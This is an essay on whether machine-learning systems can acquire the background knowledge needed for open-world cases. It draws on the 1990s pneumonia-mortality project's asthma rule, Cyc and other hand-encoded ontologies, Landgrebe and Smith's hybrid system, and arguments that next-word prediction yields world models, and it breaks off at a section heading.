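# Can machine learning acquire enough background knowledge of the world to handle open-ended cases?

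## How background knowledge catches a bad learned rule

Machine learning gets a computer to work out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. A program trained on the records of several thousand patients, including who lived and who died, can estimate the next patient's chance of survival. Doctors also learn from cases, but they check their conclusions against a large and mostly unstated knowledge of what kinds of things exist and how they behave, while the program has only those records. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can acquire the missing knowledge from data. They also disagree about whether any amount of it, however acquired, is enough when new kinds of cases keep arising. A hospital project from the 1990s shows why both questions matter.

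### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a team of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is far cheaper and, for people with weak immune systems, often safer. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes 14,199 adults whose stays at 78 American hospitals ended between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% of them died in hospital. Clinical experts picked 46 variables for each patient from more than 250. The team trained its models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

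One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for statements of the form "if these findings hold, predict this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if the patient is younger than 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. Anyone can read such a rule and dispute it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on the project and reports a rule that people did dispute. It predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma than for patients in general.

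The researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, so hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and often seek help sooner. Early and aggressive treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

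So the program had described its data correctly. The trouble lay in what the project wanted the description for. Every death rate in the records mixes the effect of an illness with the effect of what doctors did about it:

P(death | findings) = Σ P(death | findings, treatment) × P(treatment | findings)

The sum runs over the treatments that a patient might get, and the last factor describes how doctors in those 78 hospitals chose among them. As an invented example, suppose that 95 of every 100 asthmatics go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other five go to an ordinary ward, where 25% die. The death rate among asthmatics is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, well below the 11% for the whole database. A program that outputs 6% is right, but a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs the death rate of asthmatics who go home. The records do not contain that rate, since all of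 these patients were in hospital. If the hospital sends asthmatics home because of the 6% figure, it withdraws the intensive care that made the figure low.

Whether the learned pattern is an error therefore depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurance company setting aside money for next year's pneumonia patients would do better to keep the asthma effect in the model, because next year's asthmatics will presumably get intensive care too.

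Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that records covering only hospital patients have a general weakness. Their method had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They considered fixing this with a trial that assigns patients to home or hospital at random, but rejected it as unethical. Their caveat was general, and identifying the patients for whom the assumption fails required some knowledge of asthma.

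The usual safeguards of machine learning would not have caught the asthma rule either. A test set guards against rules that fit the training records by luck, but here the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the rule would have held for them too. More records would not have helped. When Cooper and colleagues trained networks on samples of increasing size, the error stopped falling appreciably at about 3,000 patients, and they concluded that more data of the same kind would probably not improve the result.

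### Why the team passed over the more accurate model

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the findings through layers of simple computing units and adjust hundreds or thousands of numerical weights until the output fits the examples. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each finding a single weight and adds them up. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots true alarms against false alarms as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so ranking asthmatics as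 safe would raise a model's score where the asthmatics in the test records had in fact survived.

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 probably overstates the network's advantage over logistic regression. The figures match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. That paper used a different, smaller set of patients than the original study (1,601 for training, 686 for testing) and a broader target, which included severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as death. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with only 1,200 training patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that its method of selecting variables had hurt its performance on the full set. The rule learner scored 0.851, a difference from the network that could be due to chance.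 On the original study's 14,199 patients, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

The network still performed better, but the team decided against it because it might have faults that nobody knew of. Asthma alone would not have been a sufficient reason, since Caruana and colleagues list several ways to correct a network for one known fault, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But they reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too, and it might have picked up others that no one could read off its weights. In their hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get unusually aggressive care, so a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma effect, but the team went forward with it because a person could find the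 weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive, or to zero.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients and 46 features with a method designed to be both accurate and readable. Its prediction is a sum:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, ten of them for pairs, and a person can view each one as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees and can't easily be read.

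Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these as well, but they wanted further investigation before anyone changed those two terms. Once a person decides to correct the asthma term, they can easily delete it, which leaves the average prediction unchanged, or redraw its graph so that asthma adds to the risk. But the records include no asthmatics treated at home, so someone has to use medical judgement to decide how much risk to add.

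Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column from the data before training does not solve the problem. Other columns are correlated with asthma, including wheezing, which is one of the 46. A model trained without the asthma column could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, where fewer people would think to look for it.

The graphs also exposed another kind of fault. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate was 0. No doctor would believe that, and the database turned out to contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. The people who compiled it had entered 0 whenever a value was normal or the medical record did not mention it. A learning program can still use such data, because it treats 0 as just another value associated with survival.

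### What the doctors knew

The doctors recognized that the asthma rule was misleading by combining several pieces of ordinary knowledge, without special research. The 46 features contain almost none of that knowledge. Seventeen cover the patient's history, nine the physical examination, thirteen the laboratory results and seven the chest X-ray.

| What the doctors took for granted | Nearest feature among the 46 |
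|---|---|
| Asthma is a lasting disease of the airways, and pneumonia on top of it is dangerous | Asthma, yes or no |
| Treatment can prevent a death that the disease would otherwise have caused | None |
| Intensive care offers closer and more aggressive treatment than a ward | None |
| Doctors choose the treatment, and choose more of it for patients they fear for | None |
| People with asthma notice trouble with their breathing and come sooner | None (one feature records arrival through the emergency room, not how soon) |
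| A patient at home does not get what a hospital provides | None; every patient in the data had been admitted |

Knowledge of this sort is *background knowledge*, which is what a person takes for granted about the world when judging a case. Most of it is never stated, such as the fact that hospitals treat people, which nobody at the meeting needed to mention. Much of it depends on an *ontology*, the kinds of things, properties and relations that a reasoner distinguishes, whether they are written down or implicit in what the reasoner has learned. A *formal ontology* is one that people write in a logical language so that a computer can reason with it. The doctors' ontology includes diseases, treatments, places, people who make decisions, and the relation of one thing causing another. The table's ontology has only patients, 46 properties of patients, and whether the patient died, so the statement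 "The treatment saved her" can't be expressed in it.

A feature for intensive care may have been enough to correct the rule about asthma, but somebody has to know that such a feature matters before collecting it. The later dataset also suggests that extra information has limits. It included people treated at home, and the network built by Cooper and colleagues recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients. But 132 of those 394 had actually been in hospital. To judge the recommendation, the researchers had to assume that these patients would have done just as well at home, the same assumption made in 1997 for a larger number of patients.

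The doctors' knowledge has limits. They inferred their explanation of the asthma rule, since none of the 46 features could confirm who had gone to intensive care. People can also use background knowledge to come up with a plausible explanation for almost anything. The 2015 model showed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance may explain the first, and that the second may be an artefact of the model or may arise because doctors treat the very old differently. People can use background knowledge to catch a bad rule only if they can see the rule. The doctors of the 1990s knew as much about chest pain as about asthma, but they never objected to the chest-pain effect because the rule learner had not produced a rule about it and nobody could see inside the network.

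### Shortcuts and open worlds

The asthma rule worked in the 78 hospitals but would have failed if used to decide whom to admit. A system's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases from which its training data came. Here, those cases were adults whom American hospitals had admitted in the late 1980s and treated as hospitals then did. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that works on the training distribution for a reason that fails elsewhere. The asthma rule was a shortcut because it worked only as long as patients with asthma received intensive care. It was a particularly nasty one because using the model would itself have changed the distribution, by sending home the patients whose treatment had made the rule true. Many other shortcuts, in models of images and of language, have nothing to do with treatment.

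An *open world* is a setting, such as a hospital, in which cases and kinds of case can turn up that nobody listed in advance. Chess is a *closed world*, where this can't happen, because the rules fix what can occur on the board. The pneumonia database nonetheless treated its patients as if the list were complete, most clearly in the convention that anything a record did not mention was normal. The researchers also closed the world on purpose by leaving out patients with AIDS or a positive HIV test, because pneumonia in such patients has different causes and a different outlook. This was a sensible use of background knowledge before any learning had begun. But none of the 46 features records HIV, so a model would score such a patient like anyone else.

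### Acquisition and coverage

This case raises two questions that people who argue about machine knowledge often confuse. The first is whether a system can learn background knowledge from data or must get it some other way. The pneumonia programs did not learn it, but they had only a table with 46 features, so their failure is weak evidence about a system that has processed a large body of medical writing. (Researchers have since had large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, review the same pneumonia data.) The second question is whether any stock of background knowledge, learned or written by hand, could give complete *coverage* of an open world. Coverage is the share of cases that a system's knowledge lets it handle correctly, whether by a stored answer or by inference. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone may believe that machines can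 learn everything doctors know and also that doctors will meet cases their knowledge does not cover.

A system can "cover" a case in several ways. The weakest is to have a stored answer. One method in the 1997 study did almost exactly this. For each new patient, it looked up the 400 most similar patients in the training data and counted how many had died. A system can also derive an answer from general knowledge. The study's features do not include pregnancy, but a doctor who knows how hospitals treat pregnant women can work out that a low death rate among them would be no reason to send them home. Finally, a system can detect that it has no answer, and report that or hand the case to a person.

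The rule learner had a default that resembles this last ability. It predicted high risk when no rule matched a patient, or when the rules for and against balanced exactly, because Ambrosino and colleagues had weighted wrong predictions of low risk more heavily than the opposite mistake. This is a reasonable precaution, but it does not amount to recognising a gap. For a 22-year-old with AIDS and an oxygen pressure of 60, the sample rule about patients under 23 matches, so the program predicts low risk without using the default, even though the researchers had judged that such patients did not belong in the model.

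Arguments about coverage have different force against each of these abilities. If an open world can produce endless new cases, no finite list of stored answers will cover them all. Finite knowledge may still be enough, because the finite rules of addition give the sum of any two whole numbers. Recognising a gap requires even less, because a system can do it without knowing the answer. It is also easy to fake, since a program that refers every patient to a doctor never misses a gap but is useless. Recognising a gap does not count towards coverage, but it determines whether a failure of coverage does harm.

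Researchers hold four positions on the two questions. Some think people must write background knowledge down in a form that a computer can reason with, because training on examples will not yield it. Others think enough data will supply it, since a system that predicts a wide enough range of text or other records well has to learn how the world works. A third group thinks machines can learn it, but only if they start with the right built-in structure or gain experience by acting on the world. A fourth group thinks no finite stock of knowledge is enough, whatever its source, because an open world will always produce cases that the stock does not cover.

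## The view that people must write the knowledge down

What the doctors knew about asthma and intensive care could be stated in a few sentences, and someone in the 1990s could have entered it into the computer in a form that a program can reason with. People who favour hand-encoding think that all ordinary knowledge has to be entered this way, because a program that only fits examples will not acquire it by itself.

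Their case rests on what people and programs can do with a written statement. A person can read it and object to it, as the doctors objected to the asthma rule. A correction takes one edit, whereas a neural network may spread the same fact over thousands of weights. A statement written for one purpose also serves others, since "a patient at home does not get what a hospital provides" is as true of a broken hip as of pneumonia. And a program can reason from it exactly. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a program that knows only that Mozart was born earlier than Beethoven and died younger. Write b for the year of birth and a for the age at death:

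b(Mozart) < b(Beethoven) and a(Mozart) < a(Beethoven), so b(Mozart) + a(Mozart) < b(Beethoven) + a(Beethoven)

Mozart therefore died first. The program needs no examples of other composers, and if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Davis and Marcus are pessimistic about most of the field, but they consider this kind of reasoning about time largely solved.

### The advice taker

In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the advice taker. People would improve it by giving it facts in a logical language, without rewriting its code, and it would deduce the immediate consequences. His example was a person at a desk at home who has to get to the airport. The program starts from statements such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), applies general rules about walking and driving, and derives the first action, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

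The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, attacked almost every part of this. McCarthy's rules let the program conclude from "A is at B" and "B is at C" that A is at C. If "at" means "near", a long enough chain of neighbours puts everything near everything. The example also ignored the time of the flight, and a taxi might be cheaper. Above all, Bar-Hillel wanted to know how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that matter for the problem in hand. (The question is a close relative of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action leaves unchanged.)

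McCarthy replied that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, and that he meant the example for studying the reasoning, not for planning a journey. He said he had not simply told the program that one can drive from home to the airport because a program that relied on such statements would need one for every pair of places in the county, and nobody remembers all of those. For 1,000 places there are 999,000 ordered pairs, and one general rule about driving within a county covers them all. Advocates of hand-encoding expect such rules to let a finite stock of knowledge cover cases that nobody listed.

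The two men disagreed most deeply about scale. McCarthy thought the conceptual difficulties had already appeared in his small example, and that adding complexity would be easy once they were solved. Bar-Hillel thought the complexity would have to grow by many orders of magnitude before the deduction was sound.

### One pronoun in logic

A single word illustrates the growth that Bar-Hillel had in mind. In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) discuss the sentence "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow." Any reader knows that "it" is the mouse, and that "it" would be the cat if the sentence ended in "quick". They point out that this takes knowledge about catching, speed, predators and prey, and about things remaining the same things over time. The table shows one way to write down some of this knowledge, invented for illustration. In the table, c stands for the cat,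 m for the mouse, the arrow for "implies", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not".

| | Axiom | In words | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught(c, m) → Chased(c, m) | To catch an animal is to have chased it | The cat waited beside the hole |
| 2 | Chased(c, m) ∧ Faster(c, m) → Caught(c, m) | A faster pursuer succeeds | The mouse had a head start |
| 3 | Chased(c, m) ∧ ¬Faster(c, m) → ¬Caught(c, m) | A pursuer that is not faster fails | The mouse ran into a corner |
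| 4 | Slow(m) ∧ ¬Slow(c) → Faster(c, m) | An ordinary pursuer outruns slow prey | A hare that is slow for a hare still outruns a tortoise |
| 5 | Slow(c) ∧ ¬Slow(m) → ¬Faster(c, m) | A slow pursuer does not outrun ordinary prey | A cheetah that is slow for a cheetah still outruns a mouse |
| 6 | ¬Slow(x), unless something indicates otherwise | Animals move at their usual speed | The cat was lame and nobody mentioned it |
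| 7 | Accept "P because Q" only if Q, with the other axioms, leads to P | A cause should bring about its effect | "It must have rained, because the street is wet" |

Suppose "it" is the mouse. Then Slow(m) holds, and ¬Slow(c) holds by axiom 6, so Faster(c, m) follows from axiom 4. In the sentence, the cat catches the mouse, so by axiom 1 there was a chase, and by axiom 2 the cat should succeed. This reading is acceptable under axiom 7. Now suppose "it" is the cat. Then ¬Slow(m) holds by axiom 6, and ¬Faster(c, m) follows from axiom 5. By axiom 3 the mouse should get away, which contradicts the sentence. So "it" is the mouse.

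Resolving this one pronoun takes seven axioms, none of which is stated in the sentence. The list would be longer without the assumptions that "it" refers to one of the two animals and that the cat that ran is the cat that caught the mouse. Handling "quick" would require more axioms. The same seven work unchanged for an owl and a vole, but they don't help with "because it was hungry", which requires axioms about appetite and risk and makes some sense whether the cat or the mouse was hungry.

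The last column of the table illustrates an obstacle that Davis and Marcus describe. Everyday reasoning is usually plausible rather than certain, so nearly every axiom has exceptions, and researchers have good theories of several kinds of plausible reasoning but no way to combine them. Another obstacle is deciding how general to make a rule. Anyone who sticks a pin into a carrot expects a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. Nobody would write an axiom just for pins and carrots, but a general rule about sharp things has to cover nails in wood, a finger through a mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole closes at once.

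### Naive physics and Cyc

Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy, proposed to write down what people know about the everyday physical world, a project he called naive physics. He planned to use first-order logic, which can state facts about individual things and general rules containing "all" and "some". According to Landgrebe and Smith, he expected to need about 10,000 predicates, the terms for properties and relations. The example of the cat and the mouse used four predicates: Caught, Chased, Faster and Slow.

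Hayes and others later wrote formal theories of matter, time, plans and other minds. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, call much of this work sophisticated and insightful, but note that researchers mostly presented it as lists of axioms and proofs, with isolated examples. It seldom became part of a system that had to perform tasks.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, by far the largest attempt to write the knowledge down, betting that somebody had to do the work. According to Davis and Marcus, the original plan was to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. That background knowledge turned out to be the real task. Brachman and Levesque give examples of such unwritten facts: people who die stay dead, and you can't pick something up unless you are near it. Lenat allowed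 ten years, and expected that once people had entered enough by hand, Cyc would be able to learn the rest by reading.

Cyc held about a million assertions (facts and rules) in the mid-1990s. *Searching for Common Sense* (Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, 2005) reported 3.2 million, covering more than 280,000 concepts. Estimates for the whole project run to about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about seven dollars an assertion, which seems cheap, but nobody knows how many assertions are enough. Lenat at first expected Cyc to begin learning freely by reading in the 1990s, but it never did.

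People have used Cyc to refine web searches, answer questions and support intelligence analysis, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to let researchers ask questions about heart and chest surgery in English. It is hard to tell how much its common-sense knowledge contributed. When Davis and Marcus reviewed the project in 2015, they found no published evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, although several organisations had made private ones. They could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense and how much with specialities such as medical records and terrorism. Outside researchers who tried to use it complained that it had more than 20,000 separate contexts, nested up to 50 levels deep, some of them nearly empty. Davis and Marcus judged that Cyc had much less influence on AI research than Wikipedia or WordNet, a fairly simple database of English word meanings.

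This secrecy makes Cyc a poor experiment. Four decades of work with only a few published successes count against it, but an outsider can't tell whether Cyc had too few assertions, the wrong ones, or no good way of using them. Brachman and Levesque favour the last explanation. By 2019 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, so it had ways to draw inferences. But a person still had to choose the question and start the machine, and Brachman and Levesque compare such a system to a calculator for facts. The doctors at the hospital pointed out that intensive care prevents deaths without being asked, because the asthma rule looked odd to them. A knowledge base could contain the same fact and never connect it with the rule, which was Bar-Hillel's original worry.

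Davis and Marcus argue that organisations have little incentive to build a complete knowledge base. The facts that people look up most often are easy to collect, but a reasoner often needs rare ones. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and hardly any text mentions this. A knowledge base that is one-tenth complete may therefore be worth much less than a tenth of a complete one, and few organisations will pay for decades of work with little return until the end.

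### Top levels and domains

Hand-encoding has worked better in projects with narrower goals. To build a formal ontology for one field, people list the kinds of things in it, arrange them in a hierarchy from general to specific, define each kind, and state which relations can hold between them. A program can then draw conclusions by inheritance. If every dog is a mammal and Lassie is a dog, whatever is true of all mammals in the ontology also holds for Lassie. People can also mark a property as a default, so that birds are taken to fly unless an exception is recorded, as for penguins.

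Most hierarchies are not as tidy as those of animals. Davis and Marcus give the example of Galileo, who was a physicist, an astronomer, a professor of mathematics, a native of Pisa and a man charged with heresy. Someone has to decide which of these are kinds of person and which are only facts about him. Two teams working separately will decide differently, and their databases won't be compatible.

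A top-level ontology reduces this problem by fixing the most general categories in advance. Basic Formal Ontology, which Smith helped to develop, supplies categories such as object, property and process, and people who build a domain ontology place their own terms under these. Landgrebe and Smith reported in 2019 that some 300 ontology projects used it, and such work has succeeded best in biology. In a simplified version for the pneumonia patients, a patient and a hospital are objects, a body temperature is a property, and a stay in intensive care is a process in which a patient takes part. If the builders also state that nothing is both an object and a process, a program can reject a record that gives a hospital stay a heart rate.

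Unlike the 46-feature table, this ontology has a category for treatments, so a program can represent who received one. But "the treatment saved her" also means that she would have died without it. To represent that, the program needs rules about what treatments do, and somebody has to supply them.

Builders also have to choose a logic, and nobody has found one that avoids giving up some of the statements it can express, some speed or some of the answers. In full first-order logic, no procedure can decide for every statement whether it follows from the axioms, because the search for a proof that does not exist may run forever. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a common standard for ontologies, avoids this by limiting what an author can state. Its relations link only two things at a time. "The nurse gave Anna oxygen on Tuesday" links four, so an author has to treat the giving as a separate thing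 and connect the nurse, Anna, the oxygen and the day to it one by one. Landgrebe and Smith add that OWL handles data that change over time badly. Cyc's builders kept a richer logic and wrote their many reasoning modules to make it fast enough.

Contradictions are another hazard of large knowledge bases, because in classical logic a contradiction lets a program prove any statement. If a knowledge base contains both P and not-P, then P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q. So if one entry says Dracula is a vampire and another says there are no vampires, a program could prove that mice are made of tin. To limit this problem, Cyc keeps such statements in separate contexts, which may contradict each other as long as each is consistent within itself. But somebody or something then has to choose the right context for each question, and this approach led to the 20,000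 contexts that outsiders found so confusing.

### Landgrebe and Smith's charges, and their hybrid

In their paper, Jobst Landgrebe, who worked at an AI firm in Cologne, and Smith, a philosopher, criticise neural networks trained on pairs of inputs and outputs without any prior knowledge of the task. They complain that such networks need enormous amounts of data, can't show how they reached an answer, and give the most probable output when a task may require the exact one. A network works only while new cases resemble its training data, and it gives no warning when they no longer do. They concede that older rule-based programs don't generalise either, but say that those programs report their failures. Networks also learn shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the green grass behind them. They can detect that smoking is associated with lung cancer, but can't determine what kind of relation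 it is unless the training examples state it.

Some of the evidence now looks weak. Landgrebe and Smith's main case was machine translation, in particular Google's 2017 Transformer network, which was trained on 36 million English-French sentence pairs and 4.5 million English-German pairs. It scored 41.8 for French and 28.4 for German on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. They thought an average bilingual speaker would deserve 75 to 85, and they attributed the gap to the network's lack of any grasp of meaning. That benchmark was doubtful even then, since two good translators who choose different words also match each other only in part. Their examples of bad translation were real, though. Google's service translated a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run as one about ordering flour, which is what "Mehl" usually means.

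Large language models, most of which descend from that same Transformer design, now translate far better than the systems of 2019. They also routinely resolve pronouns like the one in the cat-and-mouse sentence, though nobody wrote axioms 1 to 7 for them. Landgrebe and Smith had doubted whether anyone could get such knowledge into a network. They also estimated that a network would need billions of examples to learn one kind of office work, but a model already trained on a vast amount of text can often pick up a new task from a few.

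The criticisms about reliability don't depend on those examples, because a right answer doesn't show how a program reached it. In 2015 Davis and Marcus asked Google Translate to put "The electrician is working" into German, and it correctly chose the verb for labouring. When they changed the subject to "the electrician that came to fix the telephone", it chose the verb for a machine in working order. The program had been relying on which words were close together, but nobody could have known this from its translation of the short sentence. Today's models are much harder to fool, but checking a few sentences is still a poor way to find out what they rely on. Similarly, nothing in the pneumonia networks' output would have warned a doctor about what they were relying on.

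Landgrebe and Smith's own remedy combines statistics with logic. They write the procedure as

text ⇝ Γ ↷ Δ ⊢ φᵢ ∈ Ω

Statistical tools, including neural networks, first correct a text's spelling and mark its grammar. The program then translates the text into formulas in a logic rich enough for ordinary language but too rich to compute with. It converts these into simpler formulas, using stored knowledge about such things as the order of events. Finally, a theorem prover checks whether the simpler formulas imply any of a set of statements that people have written by hand for one type of document. If they imply none, the text is not of that type, and the program passes it to a person. It does the same when a computation exceeds its time limit.

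A German company used the system to check about 70,000 car window repair bills a year, worth more than €50 million. Landgrebe and Smith report that the system checked a bill in a quarter of a second, while an expert took seven to ten minutes. They also report that it made errors in fewer than 0.3% of cases, against 0.5% for the best human. These are the developers' own figures. They attribute the low error rate to the system handing over bills it can't process, but they don't state how many it hands over. An expert who could hand over the hardest bills would also make fewer mistakes.

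The system can at least hand over a case, which the pneumonia programs could not do. It can detect a gap when a bill fits none of the hand-written statements in Ω. But those statements cover only what their writers had in mind, so the system can't detect a bill that fits them and should not, for instance because a new kind of windscreen has made the standard repair dangerous.

Landgrebe and Smith state that they build a separate system for each domain, don't aim at general intelligence, and expect people to deal with the remaining cases. The 2019 paper therefore defends hand-encoding as a way to get dependable results in a domain whose limits people have set, but it does not revive Lenat's hope of writing down all of common sense. Landgrebe and Smith later argued that general machine intelligence is impossible in principle.

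### Who drafts the axioms

If labour is the main obstacle, a machine could draft the statements and leave people to check them. Cycorp, the company that Lenat set up to continue Cyc, tried this in 2005. Matuszek and colleagues describe a program that took an incomplete statement from Cyc, such as one missing the name of a militant group's founder, turned it into a search phrase, sent it to Google and translated the results into Cyc's language. Cyc then discarded whatever it could disprove. It could reject the sculptor Auguste Rodin as the founder of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, for example, because its stored facts showed that he had died decades before the group existed. The program then searched the web for the completed statement, and a person reviewed what was left.

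The program found 1,016 candidate facts. Cyc already contained 384 of them, and the second search found no support for 566. Only 61 new facts passed every check, and the reviewer judged 32 of those correct, just over half. The procedure still saved work, because the reviewer needed no training in logic and, by Matuszek and colleagues' estimate, had about 90% less to read.

Cyc's knowledge disproved only four of the 1,016 candidates, including a claim that Iran lies north of Iran. It did not rule out a claim that the Ku Klux Klan was located in Gillian Anderson, which only the second search stopped. The test may understate what Cyc could do, because Matuszek and colleagues thought one step of inference was enough to catch contradictions, and deeper inference might have caught more. Even so, Cyc's 3.2 million assertions did little of the checking that background knowledge did at the hospital.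 Cyc's knowledge was also uneven, and the people it covered in most detail tended to be Cycorp's own ontologists.

Other projects extracted facts from the web without a hand-built core. Davis and Marcus found that these did best at sorting things into categories. One system, Probase, compiled 12 million category relations with 92% accuracy. Another, NELL, assigned 90% confidence to the claim that "illustrations of swollen lymph nodes" is a lymph node, and it listed 9,047 amphibians but no poems.

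Language models are far better drafters than any of these. They can write axioms in logic or in OWL on request, without having to find a sentence of the right form on a web page. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches. A language model would suggest new assertions for Cyc and translate between English and Cyc's logic, while Cyc would check the model's output and supply reasons that a person could follow. They had not tested this plan in a working system, and the 2005 experiment suggests where it might fail. Someone would still have to separate good drafts from bad ones, as with the 32 good and 29 bad drafts in that experiment, and a language model's bad drafts are harder to spot by eye because they are so well written.

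Anyone who adopts the plan also gives up part of the original position. If a language model can draft the axioms about cats, mice and chases, it has learned some of the knowledge that people supposedly had to write down. An advocate of hand-encoding can still argue that the drafts can be checked only if they are explicit statements, but can no longer argue that a machine trained on examples learns nothing worth checking.

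## The view that enough data will supply it

People who expect data to supply background knowledge argue that a program trained to predict text on every subject will do better if it represents the things the text is about, because those things largely determine which words come next. They think the program acquires this knowledge by learning to predict well, so nobody has to enter it by hand.

### The prediction argument

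A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the model's weights to make that word more likely. The usual penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual word. The penalty is 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 6 bits if p was 1/64.

A network might have to predict the next word in this invented sentence: "Anna left an ice cube in a pan over a high flame, and when she tipped the pan over the sink an hour later, out came ..." The next word is "nothing". A network that has learned only which words occur together would favour "water", which goes with ice, pans and sinks. To give "nothing" a high probability, a network needs something equivalent to knowing that ice melts, that water boils away, and that an hour is long enough for one ice cube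 to do both. The next word should be "water" if she left the pan on the kitchen table instead, and "ice" if she left it in the freezer.

A network could memorise one such sentence, so the argument depends on the sentences being varied. Ten things to leave in a pan, ten places to leave the pan and ten lengths of time make 1,000 stories, and a few facts about melting and boiling cover them all. McCarthy gave the same reason for writing one rule about driving instead of a list of journeys. The claim here is that a network will learn the rule in training, because the rule reduces the penalty on more sentences than a memorised story does. The argument also applies to images, since representing solid objects helps a network fill in a hidden part of a photograph. Some researchers hope to teach machines physics from video.

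General facts would reduce the training penalty, but that is a doubtful reason to expect training to find them. Narrow rules also reduce the penalty, as the asthma rule did for the pneumonia programs, and researchers have found systems that predict well but lack a general model of their domain.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known historical argument for relying on learning. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation win by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available soon after a typical project ends. Sutton wrote that "building in how we think we think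 does not work in the long run". The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, summarizing the claim as more computation and less built-in knowledge always winning. The history of Cyc fits that pattern, but a record of which methods won does not show what the winning systems learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind write more directly about learning in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They say that training an agent to minimise a penalty across many domains gives it an incentive to learn a causal *world model*, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions. They speculate that such a model could let the agent solve many tasks outside its training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models trained to predict how an agent's environment will respond,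 similarly claims that predicting the next state accurately requires reasoning and knowledge. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the objective of language models is structurally mismatched with modelling the world's state, but concedes that they may still do well on many tasks.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Lenat told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that common sense consists of tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state. If so, a program that learns from text may miss many of them, because people leave out what every reader knows. What people do write can also mislead, because newspapers report the bridge that collapses rather than the thousands that stay up.

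Defenders of machine learning reply that a fact can affect the wording of a text without being stated in it. One of the unwritten facts that Brachman and Levesque mention is that dead people stay dead. Few authors state this, but after a character dies, a novel is likely to contain a funeral, a widow and a quarrel over the will, and the character seldom speaks again outside a flashback. A network has to learn these patterns to predict such passages well.

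The reply is weaker for facts that affect very few texts. To reject the glass with the cockroach in it, Davis and Marcus's robot waiter would have to combine what it had learned about insects, dirt and drinking. A language model that gets this case right may have combined such knowledge, or the example may have been in its training data, since it has been in print since 2015.

### Learning from a few examples

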